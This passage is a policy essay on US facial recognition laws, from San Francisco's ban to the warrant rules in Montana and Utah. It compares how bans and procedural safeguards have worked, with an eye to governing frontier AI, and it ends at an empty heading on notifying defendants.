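# Banning or regulating dangerous AI: the record of facial recognition laws and its bearing on frontier AI

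## What facial recognition does and the two ways of governing it

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to confirm a person's claimed identity or to identify an unknown person. American police have used it since at least 2001, according to Spivack and Garvie's *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States*, and for most of that time hardly any law dealt with it. Oregon became the first state to limit police use in 2017, with a narrow law on body cameras, and other states and a number of cities passed laws over the next few years. Some banned police from using the technology, while others allowed it on conditions such as a warrant, a written policy, a vote by elected officials or a regular report. Some of those laws have since lapsed or changed, so there is now a record of how each approach turned out.

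A similar choice has come up over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some people want to pause its development. Others want it to continue under rules, which may build on frontier safety frameworks. In these published policies, AI developers state which safeguards apply at each level of model capability. The facial recognition laws are old enough that some of their results are known.

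### How a police search works

A search starts with a probe image, a photograph of the person officers want to identify, often a still from a security camera. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, divides the software's work into three steps. First, the software detects whether the image contains a face. Next, it extracts the face's features and turns them into a template, a mathematical representation of the face. Then it compares the template with those of known faces and gives each pair a similarity score, a measure of how closely the two match.

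The known faces are stored in a reference database, typically of mugshots or driver's license photographs. Clearview AI, which sells searches to police, says its much larger collection has more than 50 billion images, according to Royal Examiner's *Facial Recognition in Policing is Getting State-by-State Guardrails*.

The software gives the officer a list of candidates ranked by score. The list depends on two settings, the maximum number of candidates and the threshold, which is the lowest score that gets a photograph onto the list. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, shows how much the threshold affected searches against about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 2010 on that algorithm's scale, 5% of searches for people who were not in the database still produced a candidate. At thresholds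 between 3052 and 3981, none of these searches did, and every search for a person who was in the database ranked the right person first. At 7727, the software missed the right person in 5% of searches for people who were in the database.

So the algorithm made no mistakes across a range of settings. But the probe images came from 401 volunteers and were mostly well posed and in focus. Grainy images from a shop's ceiling camera are harder to match, and the laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold in each case to suit the image quality.

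Investigators can also search with no threshold. NIST, the federal standards agency that runs the main American tests, distinguishes two modes. In "investigational" mode, human examiners look through perhaps dozens of candidates, while identification mode uses a high threshold and returns very short lists. The British evaluation assumed lists of up to 200 candidates for police work. If the database holds one photograph per person, at least 199 of the candidates on a full list are the wrong person, however good the algorithm is.

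A human then decides whether any candidate is the person in the probe image and what to do about it. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a robbery at a watch store. An expert witness later testified that Williams was only the ninth-best match for the man on the security footage. Detectives put Williams's expired license photograph in an array and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor who had not been at the scene. The contractor picked Williams, and the police held him for 30 hours without having checked where he was on the day of the robbery. Most of the mistakes happened after the software had finished, so a rule requiring accuracy tests for the algorithm would not have caught them, but a rule requiring police to find independent evidence might have.

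### Verification, identification and live scanning

Unlocking a phone with one's face is one-to-one verification, in which the software compares a new image with a single known face. A police search is one-to-many identification, in which the software compares an image with every face in a database. Nearly all the controversy concerns identification, but a carelessly worded law can cover both. Spivack and Garvie note that San Francisco had to amend its ban within months so that city employees could use the face lock on their work phones.

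Police searches also differ in timing. Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored photograph with a database after an event. Live facial recognition scans faces on a camera feed as people pass and alerts officers to matches with a watchlist, a short database of people the police are looking for. In an intermediate case, an officer photographs someone in the street with a phone and runs the search at once. Live scanning searches everyone who walks by, and most of them are not on the watchlist, so false matches are a greater concern. Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows* describes an older NIST study that warned deployers about this problem in crowds.

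Accounts differ on how much live scanning American police do. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, knew of no documented case of untargeted scanning by US police. About a year later, the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* listed New Orleans among the places where networked cameras had been sending watchlist alerts to officers' phones for years.

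### Why a small error rate is not small in a large database

For one-to-one verification, NIST sets the threshold so that at most one comparison in 100,000, or one in a million, produces a false match, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* explains. One in a million sounds negligible, and for a phone it is. Now take the same setting to a database of 12.3 million people, the number in the main NIST test set that Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, used, and search for someone who is not in it:

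12,300,000 comparisons × 1/1,000,000 = 12.3 expected false matches

That is about a dozen innocent people from a single search. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would be 123. At one in a million, a search of 180,000 photographs, the size of the British test, would return 0.18 innocent people on average, so about one search in six would return at least one.

This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true because relatives look alike. Operators of one-to-many systems know all this and set much stricter thresholds. NIST's identification tests allow a false candidate in only 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, a company that entered the tests. By the same arithmetic, meeting that limit with a database of 12.3 million people requires a false-match rate of about one in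 four billion comparisons. With stricter thresholds, the software misses more of the people who are in the database.

A larger database also makes the closest wrong match look more like the person sought, whatever threshold is set. Margaret Kovera, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Royal Examiner that this resemblance makes it easy for a witness to pick the wrong person from a photo array. A witness who confirms a match may be confirming only that the software found a lookalike.

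### Bans, moratoria and procedural safeguards

A ban is a law that forbids a use or a technology with no end date. A moratorium is a prohibition meant to be temporary. Spivack and Garvie distinguish time-bound moratoria, which end on a set date, from directive ones, which last until a legislature or a task force has taken a specified action. A procedural safeguard permits a use but requires steps such as a warrant, a test, human review, notice to the defendant, or a report. Safeguards are usually enacted through one of two kinds of law. A use-policy statute is a state law that permits police facial recognition on stated conditions. A surveillance oversight ordinance is a city law that requires elected officials to approve each surveillance technology and the policy for its use.

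Actual laws fall across the whole range. At the strict end, San Francisco and Boston forbid their own agencies to use facial recognition, and Portland, Oregon, also restricts private businesses. Vermont has what the Congressional Research Service calls a near-total moratorium, with an exception for investigating the sexual exploitation of minors. Springfield, Massachusetts, paused its use until 2025. Maine's law is a hybrid that, according to the ACLU of Maine, prohibits the technology in most of government and strictly regulates its use by police.

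Other states let police run facial recognition searches under certain conditions. Montana and Utah require a warrant except in emergencies, and Maryland limits searches to listed serious crimes. Washington requires an agency to produce an accountability report before it adopts a system. Alabama has a weaker limit, which bars police from making an arrest based on a match alone. Oregon's law covers only body-camera footage.

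The range ends, past Oregon, with jurisdictions that have no law at all. The Reason Foundation counts 35 states without clear, binding statewide standards for police, and Congress has passed no comprehensive statute for federal agencies. A legislature can pass neither a ban nor rules, which is easy to forget in debates about choosing between them. Spivack and Garvie describe how police used facial recognition without such laws. By 2016 a quarter of the country's nearly 18,000 police agencies had access to a face recognition system, and 31 states let police search driver's license photographs. In Florida, sheriff's officers arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 for selling fifty dollars' worth of crack cocaine. The only link between Lynch and the sale was a search that had returned five possible matches. Lynch and his lawyer received no information about the search, not even the names of the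 other four, and a court sentenced Lynch to eight years in prison.

A ban that fails to pass leaves the police with no law limiting their use of facial recognition, and so does a moratorium that expires. California prohibited facial recognition on body cameras for three years. Laperruque reports that the prohibition expired in January 2023 and that the state had not replaced it two years later. A weak rule therefore has to be compared with having no rule, as well as with a ban.

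### From 2019 to late 2026

- May 2019: San Francisco becomes the first major US city to ban government use, in the account of the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026).
- March 2020: Washington's governor signs the first state law that sharply curbs police use, according to The Star's *Washington State signs facial recognition curbs into law; critics want ban* (2020).
- July 2020: ten municipalities have bans, all of them in California and Massachusetts.
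- End of 2020: the number of cities with bans reaches about 18, by the count in Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Five more follow in 2021, then none in 2022 or the first half of 2023.
- 2022: Virginia replaces its year-old ban on local police use with guidelines that allow broad use, as Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* reports.
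- 2023 and 2024: Montana, and then Utah, become the first states to require a warrant.
- February 2026: a Minnesota legislator introduces a bill against all state and local government use, which Townhall's *This State's Lawmakers Are Pushing a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition* (2026) covers.
- September 2026: members of Congress revive a moratorium on federal biometric surveillance that only explicit authorization by Congress would lift, according to Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*.

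The push for city bans had mostly faded by the end of 2021, and the states that acted after that mostly set conditions on use.

Published totals of these laws disagree because they count different things. The *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), from the Security Industry Association, the equipment sellers' trade group, lists 13 states and 23 localities as of December 2025. It includes any law "specifically addressing" the technology, whether the law prohibits it or only sets conditions, so 23 is not the number of local bans. Laperruque, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, counted 15 states at the end of 2024, including any limit on police use, however narrow, but no other uses. His total includes New Jersey, where the rule comes from an appellate court, which may explain part of the gap between the two totals. It also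 includes New Hampshire because of a body-camera law. That entry is debatable because the Tenth Amendment Center (2024), another advocacy group, reports that a New Hampshire law of July 2024 bars live face surveillance without a warrant.

The best working figure for late 2026 is that about 15 states put some limit on police use of facial recognition, and roughly two dozen localities have a ban or restriction of their own. The figure of 23 states in Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) instead counts states with laws against the mass scraping of biometric data. Other laws cover only shops. Fanelli (2026), in *New law will require Monroe County stores to declare use of facial*, describes a New York county that now makes stores tell customers when they collect biometric data, a rule that does not limit the police.

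### What the evidence has to settle

A ban can fail because legislators repeal it, as Virginia's soon did, or because police get around it while it is in force. A department that may not run a search might still ask a neighboring agency to run one. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), which examined 17 bans, pointed out that the software was already ubiquitous in public and private hands when cities forbade their police to use it.

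Failures of regulation can be harder to notice than failures of a ban. A statute may require a warrant, a report or independent evidence, but officers may skip the step or complete it without changing anything else they do. Determining whether the rules constrain the police requires audits, court records and evidence of what happens to departments that ignore them.

It is hardest to establish whether rules entrench the technology, meaning that they make it harder to remove later than it would have been without them. Spivack and Garvie record a version of this worry among advocates, who feared that a limited law would use up the available political capital and perhaps rule out a stronger one. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without a rule. The nearest test is withdrawal, when an authority stops using a technology it had already deployed. If rules entrench facial recognition,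 withdrawals should be rarer in places that regulated it than in comparable places that did not.

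## The case for banning police facial recognition

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, worry more about what happens when police facial recognition works than about its mistakes, which are where critics usually begin. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they liken the technology to the Trojan horse: people will let it in because it saves them typing a password or finds their children in summer camp photos, and governments will end up with a means of control too tempting not to use.

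In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement From Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) apply this to the police and call for an outright ban. The bill they backed, which had "moratorium" in its title, would have barred federal agencies from using the technology and withheld some federal money from state and local police in places without their own moratorium.

### What people would lose

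Hartzog and Selinger want to protect obscurity, the practical difficulty of finding out who someone is. A person who walks across town passes hundreds of strangers and many cameras, but hardly any of those strangers could name them. Anyone who wanted the name would have to follow the person home or show a photograph around. The information is not secret, but it takes hours to collect, so the police can collect it only for the few people they have some reason to care about. Facial recognition removes most of that work. Barrett (2020), a Georgetown lawyer who wants a ban to protect adults as well as children, counts the loss of "practical obscurity" among the harms that fall on nearly everyone.

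American constitutional law gives obscurity little protection. Courts have not historically applied the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches to what people willingly expose in public, and most people expose their faces whenever they go out. Selinger and Hartzog see some change in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where the Supreme Court held that people keep some protection in public places. Matthew Kugler, a law professor who opposes blanket bans, describes a similar difficulty in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition* (2023). He notes that facial recognition looks harmless because it only compares one picture with another, but that if a system worked well and covered a whole city, nobody could walk down a street without leaving a permanent record.

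Selinger and Hartzog give several reasons to treat faces differently from fingerprints, which police already keep. Nobody can collect fingerprints from across a street, or take a whole crowd's in one photograph. Covering one's face usually looks more suspicious than covering one's hands. Software can guess at a person's emotions or demographic group from a face, while a fingerprint only establishes identity. The collections of faces are also larger, and they cite a federal audit office's figures of about 640 million photographs that the FBI could scan, against 145 million fingerprint records. Finally, a face is very hard to change if a database leaks.

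Consent, the usual remedy in privacy law, does little to protect people from facial recognition. Boing Boing's *Why we should ban facial recognition technology everywhere* (2019), which summarizes a newspaper article by the same two scholars, jokes that the way to opt out is to stay indoors. A driver cannot get a license without a photograph. Clearview AI scraped the three billion faces it held in 2020 from the internet without asking anyone's permission.

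### Why better accuracy would not help

Selinger and Hartzog think police facial recognition becomes harder to defend as it improves, because officials will use an accurate system more often and for more things. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false match, has said that even if the software becomes accurate, he does not want his daughters' faces in a government database, or officers at the door because a camera recorded the girls at a protest.

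Selinger and Hartzog particularly fear that people may stay away from protests or places of worship because they expect to end up on a watchlist. They also fear that once the police can identify anyone, they could enforce trivial offenses selectively, as a pretext for going after journalists or whistleblowers. The evidence that people stay away is thin. The scholars cite reports that police used facial recognition to find and arrest people protesting the death of Freddie Gray in police custody, but they give no data on how many others stayed home as a result.

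The argument for a ban is mainly a forecast. In 2026 Hartzog and Selinger were still defending an absolute prohibition, and they described their reasoning as a soft form of determinism. They accept that the future is not fixed, but they think a tool's ease of use, human nature, and the incentives of the people who hold the tool make some outcomes much more likely than others.

The forecast also explains why they reject milder rules for this technology in particular. An essay on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society grants that cars, databases and the internet have done enough good to justify keeping them under rules that tolerate some risk. It argues that facial recognition is different, and calls consent requirements, limits on use and vendors' contractual promises "half-measures". Hartzog adds in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that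 even benign uses accustom people to the technology.

### Unequal policing

The argument about race has two parts, which people often conflate, and the first concerns errors. Selinger and Hartzog wrote in 2020 that the software was most biased against women and people of color, so wrongful stops and arrests would fall hardest on them. *Facing State-Created Danger in Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a law review comment, still finds disproportionate misidentification of people from marginalized racial groups when police use the technology "irresponsibly". That qualifier considerably weakens the case for a ban, since a supporter of regulation would reply that rules exist to prevent irresponsible use.

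The other part concerns where the police use the system, and better software would not fix it. Suppose that one search in a hundred leads officers to an innocent person, whatever that person's race. If police run 1,000 searches for suspects in one neighborhood and 200 in another of the same size, the first neighborhood gets ten false leads and the second gets two. An accuracy test would not reveal this disparity, because the error rate is the same in both neighborhoods. Selinger and Hartzog argue that American surveillance has historically fallen on immigrants, the poor and people of color, and they expect facial recognition to do the same.

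### The cost of checking

Another practical argument for a ban, which does not depend on any forecast about oppression, is that compliance is easier to check. If the law permits searches for serious crimes with a warrant, an auditor needs a log of every search, the warrant for each one, the offense under investigation and the facts behind any claimed emergency. Under a ban, the auditor needs to know only whether anyone ran a search or used the result of one.

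San Francisco is a useful comparison because one chapter of its code bans facial recognition and sets up an approval and reporting process for other surveillance technology, such as license plate readers. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition surveillance technology*, the police expected compliance to take two to four full-time employees. They said they were not using facial recognition, so presumably most of that work came from the approval and reporting process rather than the ban.

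Five years later the city scaled back the process. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a policy for it, and keep using it after that unless the supervisors vote to disapprove. In December the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) cut the number of items required in departments' surveillance reports from eleven to five and made the reports due every two years after the first, instead of every year. Neither change altered the ban, which applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so the looser approval process does not create an exception to it.

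This supports the claim that a bright-line rule is easier to maintain, at least in theory. But even a short prohibition can be hard to apply, as the city found in the ban's first year.

### San Francisco's ban, clause by clause

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) made it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology, or any information obtained from it. The ordinance does not define the four verbs. On their ordinary meanings:

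- **Obtain** covers getting the software, whether by purchase, as a gift or on a free trial.
- **Retain** covers keeping a system that the department already had.
- **Access** covers logging in to a system that somebody else owns, such as a vendor's website.
- **Use** covers running a search.

San Francisco's ban forbids police to obtain, retain, or use information from facial recognition, as well as the software itself. An officer who asks a neighboring police force to run a search and receives a name has obtained such information. Keeping the name in the case file counts as retaining it, and putting that person's photograph in a lineup counts as using it. A ban on the software alone would have allowed all of this.

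Later in 2019 the Berkeley City Council (2019) considered wording with a fifth verb, "request". San Francisco's text mentions requests only in an exception. A department that receives information by accident has not broken the law if it did not ask for the information and logs the event in its surveillance report. So a San Francisco officer who asks another agency for a search and gets no answer has arguably done nothing unlawful, while the same request would violate the Berkeley wording.

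The definition of the technology caused trouble sooner. It covers any automated process that helps to identify or verify a person from the face, including the face lock on a phone. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), an amendment passed that December, allows a department to possess a device with built-in facial recognition if four conditions hold: the device's other functions are essential to city work, the department did not acquire it for the face function, nobody can delete that function, and the department does not use it. Before buying such a device, officials must make written findings that it meets similar conditions, and each department that has one must certify its compliance every year. As worded, the amendment lets employees carry a phone with a face lock but not unlock it with their faces, which is stricter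 than the usual short account that it let them use the lock.

The amended ban also covers only technology on "City-issued" software, products or devices. Read literally, it does not cover a search an officer runs with a private account on a private phone.

The 2019 ordinance also does not bind the district attorney or the sheriff in their investigative and prosecutorial work if they certify in writing that they need a particular technology. They must either explain how the ordinance would obstruct that work or declare that even an explanation would obstruct it. The ban does not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port. An emergency clause lets departments use surveillance technology for up to seven days without following the chapter's provisions when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It is unclear whether that clause suspends the ban, because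 the chapter's definition of surveillance technology includes facial recognition, but the word "notwithstanding" suggests that the ban takes precedence.

### Who can sue

Before suing, a person affected by a violation must give the city written notice. If the department corrects the problem within 30 days, the person cannot sue. Otherwise, the person can ask a court for an injunction, a declaration that the city broke the law, or a writ ordering officials to do their duty. The city pays the legal fees of a plaintiff who wins. The ordinance provides no damages, so a person wrongly arrested after an illegal search would have to seek compensation under some other law. It also sets no criminal penalty, because the supervisors removed a draft clause that would have made knowing violations a misdemeanor.

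The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that officials rarely have the resources to police other officials and often do not want to report their peers. That leaves enforcement largely to private plaintiffs, few of whom can afford to sue unless they can recover their legal fees.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that three supervisors introduced a bill in September 2025 to abolish the fees. One of them, Matt Dorsey, called the lawsuits a shakedown and accused Brian Hofer, the activist credited with writing the ordinance, of seeking to profit from it. Hofer's nonprofit, Secure Justice, had sued the city in 2024. According to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*, the suit alleges, among other things, that police broke the ban by having outside agencies run searches, and that Secure Justice received documents confirming this in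 2021. If so, at least two years passed between the discovery of the breach and the lawsuit, even though the rule was simple.

### Portland's private ban and Maine's near-ban

Portland, Oregon, passed two ordinances together. One bans city bureaus from acquiring or using facial recognition. The other, the City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, took effect in January 2021 and applies to private entities in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. It bans only use, so a shop may own the software as long as it does not run it there. The drafters also avoided San Francisco's trouble with phones by defining face recognition as a one-to-many search and expressly exempting people unlocking their own devices.

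Portland's remedy is much stronger than San Francisco's. A person injured by a material violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. A shop that scanned its customers for 90 days could owe one plaintiff $90,000.

EFF wants to ban police use but opposes a ban on private use, partly because people may want to use the technology to show how dangerous it is when governments use it. For private use, it prefers a law requiring businesses to get each person's consent first.

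Maine's law, the Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021), covers state, county and municipal government. Its prohibition is even wider than San Francisco's, since it also forbids officials to possess the technology, request a search, or arrange for a third party to use it for them. But police may request a search when they have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person in an image committed a serious crime. They may also request one to identify a dead person or to help identify someone missing or endangered.

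Even then, a police department must ask the state's Bureau of Motor Vehicles to run the search or, for FBI and out-of-state databases, send the request through the State Police, except in an emergency. Both agencies keep public logs of who requested each search, the offense, and the race and sex of the person under investigation. A match alone cannot justify an arrest.

The ACLU's *Maine Enacts Strongest Statewide Facial Recognition Regulations in the Country* calls the exceptions "extremely limited", but one of them looks fairly wide. It lets officials use evidence from a facial recognition search if the evidence relates to the investigation of a specific crime. Unlike the Berkeley wording, it does not require that the evidence arrived unsolicited.

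| | San Francisco | Portland's private ban | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | City departments | Private entities in places open to the public | State, county and municipal government |
| Forbidden acts | Obtain, retain, access, use | Use | Obtain, retain, possess, access, request, use, or arrange through others |
| Main exceptions | Unsolicited information; built-in features that the department does not use | Legal duties; unlocking one's own device; face detection on social media | Serious crimes; missing, endangered or dead people; fraud checks at the motor vehicle bureau |
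| Remedies | Court order and legal fees | Damages or $1,000 a day; possible legal fees | Court order; exclusion of evidence; staff discipline |

The exclusion of evidence under Maine's law may matter more than the right to sue, because a defense lawyer can invoke it in an ongoing prosecution without filing a separate lawsuit. But the lawyer has to know that a facial recognition search took place, and Willie Allen Lynch's case in Florida showed how little the defense may learn.

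### Lost cases and neutral tools

The obvious objection to a ban is that some crimes will go unsolved. When San Francisco passed its ban, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that good oversight could ensure appropriate use (Fortune, 2019). Selinger and Hartzog answer that there is no future in which people are better off overall with facial recognition, but they do not estimate how many cases it solves or how many of those the police could have solved by other means. Without such numbers, their conclusion depends on how likely and how bad one thinks the feared abuses are. Maine's legislators avoided having to choose between preventing abuses and solving crimes by still allowing the searches with the strongest justification.

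Another objection is that no technology is oppressive in itself, since the same search can find a kidnapped child or a dissident. In the R Street Institute's *Democrats Weigh Restricting Private-Sector Use of Facial Recognition*, Caleb Watney, a fellow at the think tank, dismisses comparisons between facial recognition and plutonium as little more than sloganeering. Phrases like "perfect tool for oppression" do invite that response. But soft determinism requires only that some uses be so cheap and tempting that the people in charge will drift toward them, even if the software itself is not evil. One can test that claim by watching what police departments do.

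David Scalzo, an early investor in Clearview, told the reporter Kashmir Hill that "you can't ban technology", even if it leads to a dystopian future (Reason, 2024). His forecast is close to Hartzog and Selinger's, but they disagree about what a law can do. San Francisco, Portland and Maine barred particular institutions from using the software, which is a more modest goal than eliminating it.

### Banning only what people reject

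Kugler suggests deciding which uses to ban by asking the public. In October 2022, 958 Americans, sampled with quotas to match the census, rated their comfort with 15 government uses of facial recognition. The percentages below combine respondents who were somewhat or very comfortable.

| Use | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Searching a city's live cameras for a missing child | over 80% |
| Identifying a murder suspect from a stored image | 78.3% |
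| Identifying a car thief from a stored image | 71.8% |
| Searching a city's live cameras for a car thief | 68.5% |
| Identifying a witness to a murder | 62.9% |
| Scanning a marathon crowd for people with outstanding warrants | 53.9% |
| Fining jaywalkers | 41.2% |
| Identifying people at an opponent's political rally | under 40% |

In a second study, participants were first given negative information about the technology's accuracy, and most remained comfortable with most uses. Kugler also found no significant differences by race or gender, which counts against the idea that a white majority is imposing its preferences on everyone else. But the sample included only about 130 Black respondents, so Kugler could have missed a modest difference.

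Kugler treats these results as the minimum for restrictions. Government should not do what makes a majority uncomfortable, and Kugler would also forbid some uses that a majority accepts, such as scanning a marathon crowd for people with outstanding warrants. The proposal rules out general scanning in streets and parks. Police could identify someone from an image only with a warrant and only for a serious crime. To track someone live, they would also have to show that other methods had failed or were impractical, and get a senior official's approval, as they must for a wiretap. A separate exception for emergencies would require records and later audits. The limit to serious crimes partly answers the worry about pretexts, since protesters may well block traffic or litter but rarely commit serious crimes.

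A supporter of a ban can object that the survey asked about each use separately, although the uses share equipment. More than 80% of respondents were comfortable with using the technology to find a missing child and under 40% with using it to identify everyone at a rally, but any camera network that can do one can also do the other. Kugler notes that Andrew Ferguson, another law professor, would prefer that nobody build the tracking system. Kugler trusts warrants and audits to keep the two uses separate, while Hartzog and Selinger expect those safeguards to fail.

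## The case for allowing it under rules

Kugler's trust in warrants and audits matters only if the searches are worth having, and the police say they are. The New York Police Department reported that its facial recognition unit handled 9,850 requests in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including possible matches in 68 murders and 66 rapes. But a possible match is only a lead, and these figures do not show how many leads were right or how many of the cases detectives could have solved without the software.

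### What the searches produce

The Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2024) gives details of each of the 45 requests that the State Police received over 13 months. Fourteen produced a potential match: three for unidentified dead people, four in drug cases, four in thefts or frauds, and one each in a homicide, a rape and an indecent exposure. That is about one possible lead a month in a state of seven million people. A supporter of rules can say that the law limits the technology to a small number of cases, though a supporter of a ban can reply that Massachusetts would therefore lose little by giving it up.

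Six Maryland agencies reported 86 searches and 49 possible matches for 2024 (Berman, 2026, *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases*). The ratio of possible matches to searches was about 57% in Maryland, 31% in Massachusetts and 25% in New York, but these rates do not measure how well the software works, because they depend partly on the threshold each department uses.

In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, Johnson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the technology's effect on crime. Because police in different cities adopted it in different years, the researchers could compare changes in violence after adoption with changes over the same years elsewhere. Across 268 cities between 1997 and 2020, adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and the researchers found no increase in racial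 disparities in arrests for violent crimes.

This is better evidence than a count of leads, but cities choose when to adopt facial recognition. A department that buys the software may also be buying cameras or hiring analysts, and some of the apparent benefit could come from those changes instead. Also, hardly any laws governed police facial recognition searches for most of those years, so the result provides little evidence on whether the benefit would remain if police needed a warrant.

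There is even less evidence on missing people, although finding a missing child was the most popular use in Kugler's survey. The closest figures are from Massachusetts, where seven requests to identify dead people produced the three potential matches. The *Facial Recognition Annual Data (FRAD) Report* from Montgomery County, Maryland, describes a free tool that the county's police have for comparing photographs of possible trafficking victims with online advertisements.

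### Who should decide

In *Democratic Policing* (2015), the law professors Barry Friedman and Maria Ponomarenko argue that legislation or public rulemaking should come before the police adopt a practice. Their argument does not depend on how many crimes the police solve. Most government agencies need authority from a legislature to act, and they must usually publish proposed rules and hear from the public first. Police departments have a general mandate to enforce the law and largely decide for themselves how to do it. Courts review their methods afterwards, usually in the case of one defendant, and ask only whether the police met the constitutional minimum.

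Facial recognition fits their complaint, since police used it for well over a decade with almost no law to guide them. Utah has adopted something close to their remedy. The Utah Legislature's *Governmental Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) requires most agencies that want to search their own photographs to announce the plan at least 30 days ahead, take written comments, consider them and publish a decision, which nobody has a right to appeal.

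Friedman and Ponomarenko's argument is a reason to have some law rather than none, but it does not favor rules over a ban. San Francisco's supervisors banned the technology by a public vote, which is as democratic as anything Utah did.

### Laws that legislatures will pass

Utah's Senate passed the state's 2024 surveillance bill unanimously, according to Deseret News (2024). Montana's legislature studied the technology for two years before its 2023 law, and during that time one of its committees heard from state agencies about a possible moratorium. Kenneth Bogner, the Republican who sponsored the resulting bill, told Smith that it was a start on "putting sideboards on the government" (*GOP bill would limit how MT law can use facial recognition technology*).

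An unusual coalition supported Maryland's 2024 bill. The witness list on FastDemocracy's *Criminal Procedure* page shows a county prosecutor, the police chiefs and sheriffs, and the state public defender's office all in favor. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund opposed it. The ACLU of Maryland thinks the police should not use facial recognition at all, but after the bill passed, it wrote to the State Police to ask for minimum protections.

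In states like these, the realistic alternative to rules was probably no law. That gives a legislator who would prefer a ban but cannot get the votes a strong reason to support rules. However, police chiefs may support a bill because it does little to restrict them.

Supporters of rules also fear that a ban would lead police to search in secret. Officers can use a lawful system openly, but under a ban, an officer who still wants a name has to ask a friend at another agency or open a private account, and then has every reason to keep quiet about it. An officer who cannot get a warrant under the rules faces the same temptation, though, so the argument works best for rules that are easy to satisfy, which tend to restrain the police least.

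### Warrants in Montana and Utah

The Montana Legislature's *Use of facial recognition technology by law enforcement* (2023) requires police to get a warrant before a search, based on probable cause that the unidentified person in the image committed, witnessed or was the victim of a serious crime. If someone faces an imminent threat, police may search first, but they must get a warrant within 24 hours and stop if the judge refuses. To find a missing person or identify a dead one, they need a court order, which a judge can grant if the information is likely to be relevant.

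Laperruque argues that requiring a warrant does little to hinder honest investigators. Police mostly want to identify someone whom a camera caught committing a crime, and the photograph itself then provides probable cause, which a photograph of people entering a mosque would not. But Laperruque worries about searches to identify witnesses, because after one assault at a large protest, police could claim that dozens of other protesters might have seen it.

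A warrant leaves an application and a judge's decision on file, which a defendant can request under Montana's ordinary discovery rules. If the police break the law, they must delete the data, and courts cannot admit it as evidence. Victims can also sue, and the Montana Legislature's *Penalty* (2023) sets minimum damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Those amounts rise to $5,000 and $10,000 for breaches of the law's general prohibitions. A search without a warrant arguably qualifies for the higher amounts, because the general prohibition covers every use the law does not specifically permit.

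Commentators disagree about what Utah's warrant rule covers. The Utah Legislature's *Public Surveillance Prohibition Amendments* (2024) requires a warrant and a published policy before a government body uses software to identify someone from "the digital monitoring of an area". Laperruque thinks this clearly covers every police use of facial recognition to identify people, while the Tenth Amendment Center thinks the law excludes facial recognition. The wording seems to support a reading in between, which covers a still from a shop's security camera but not a picture from a suspect's Instagram page, because only the still comes from monitoring an area. The rule also has wide exceptions for places such as airports, schools and courthouses, and for documented threats of violence by a specific person.

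Utah's 2021 law also covers searches outside the warrant rule if they use a government photograph database. An officer must send a written request with facts showing a "fair probability" that the person is connected to a felony, a violent crime or a threat to life. A trained employee runs the search and compares any match by eye, and then a colleague or supervisor gives a second opinion. If the two disagree, the officer learns only that the search returned no results. Government employees make the decision instead of a judge, but their review can catch false matches that a warrant would miss, since a judge approves the search before anyone has seen the candidates.

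### Limits on the crime

Maryland does not require a warrant for facial recognition searches. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024) lists the offenses for which police may run one, including violent crimes, human trafficking, child abuse, stalking, hate crimes and importing fentanyl. The police decide whether a case fits, and their annual report must give the type of crime behind each search. One item is much vaguer than the rest and covers any crime in circumstances that present "a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security", which a determined department could apply to many cases.

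If police run a facial recognition search to investigate a crime the law does not list, prosecutors generally cannot use the result or any evidence derived from it. The derived evidence can still help justify a warrant or be used at a preliminary hearing if one of the usual exceptions for illegally obtained evidence applies.

Massachusetts has no such limit. More than half of the 45 requests in its report were about theft, break-ins or fraud, and one was about shoplifting.

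### Telling the defendant

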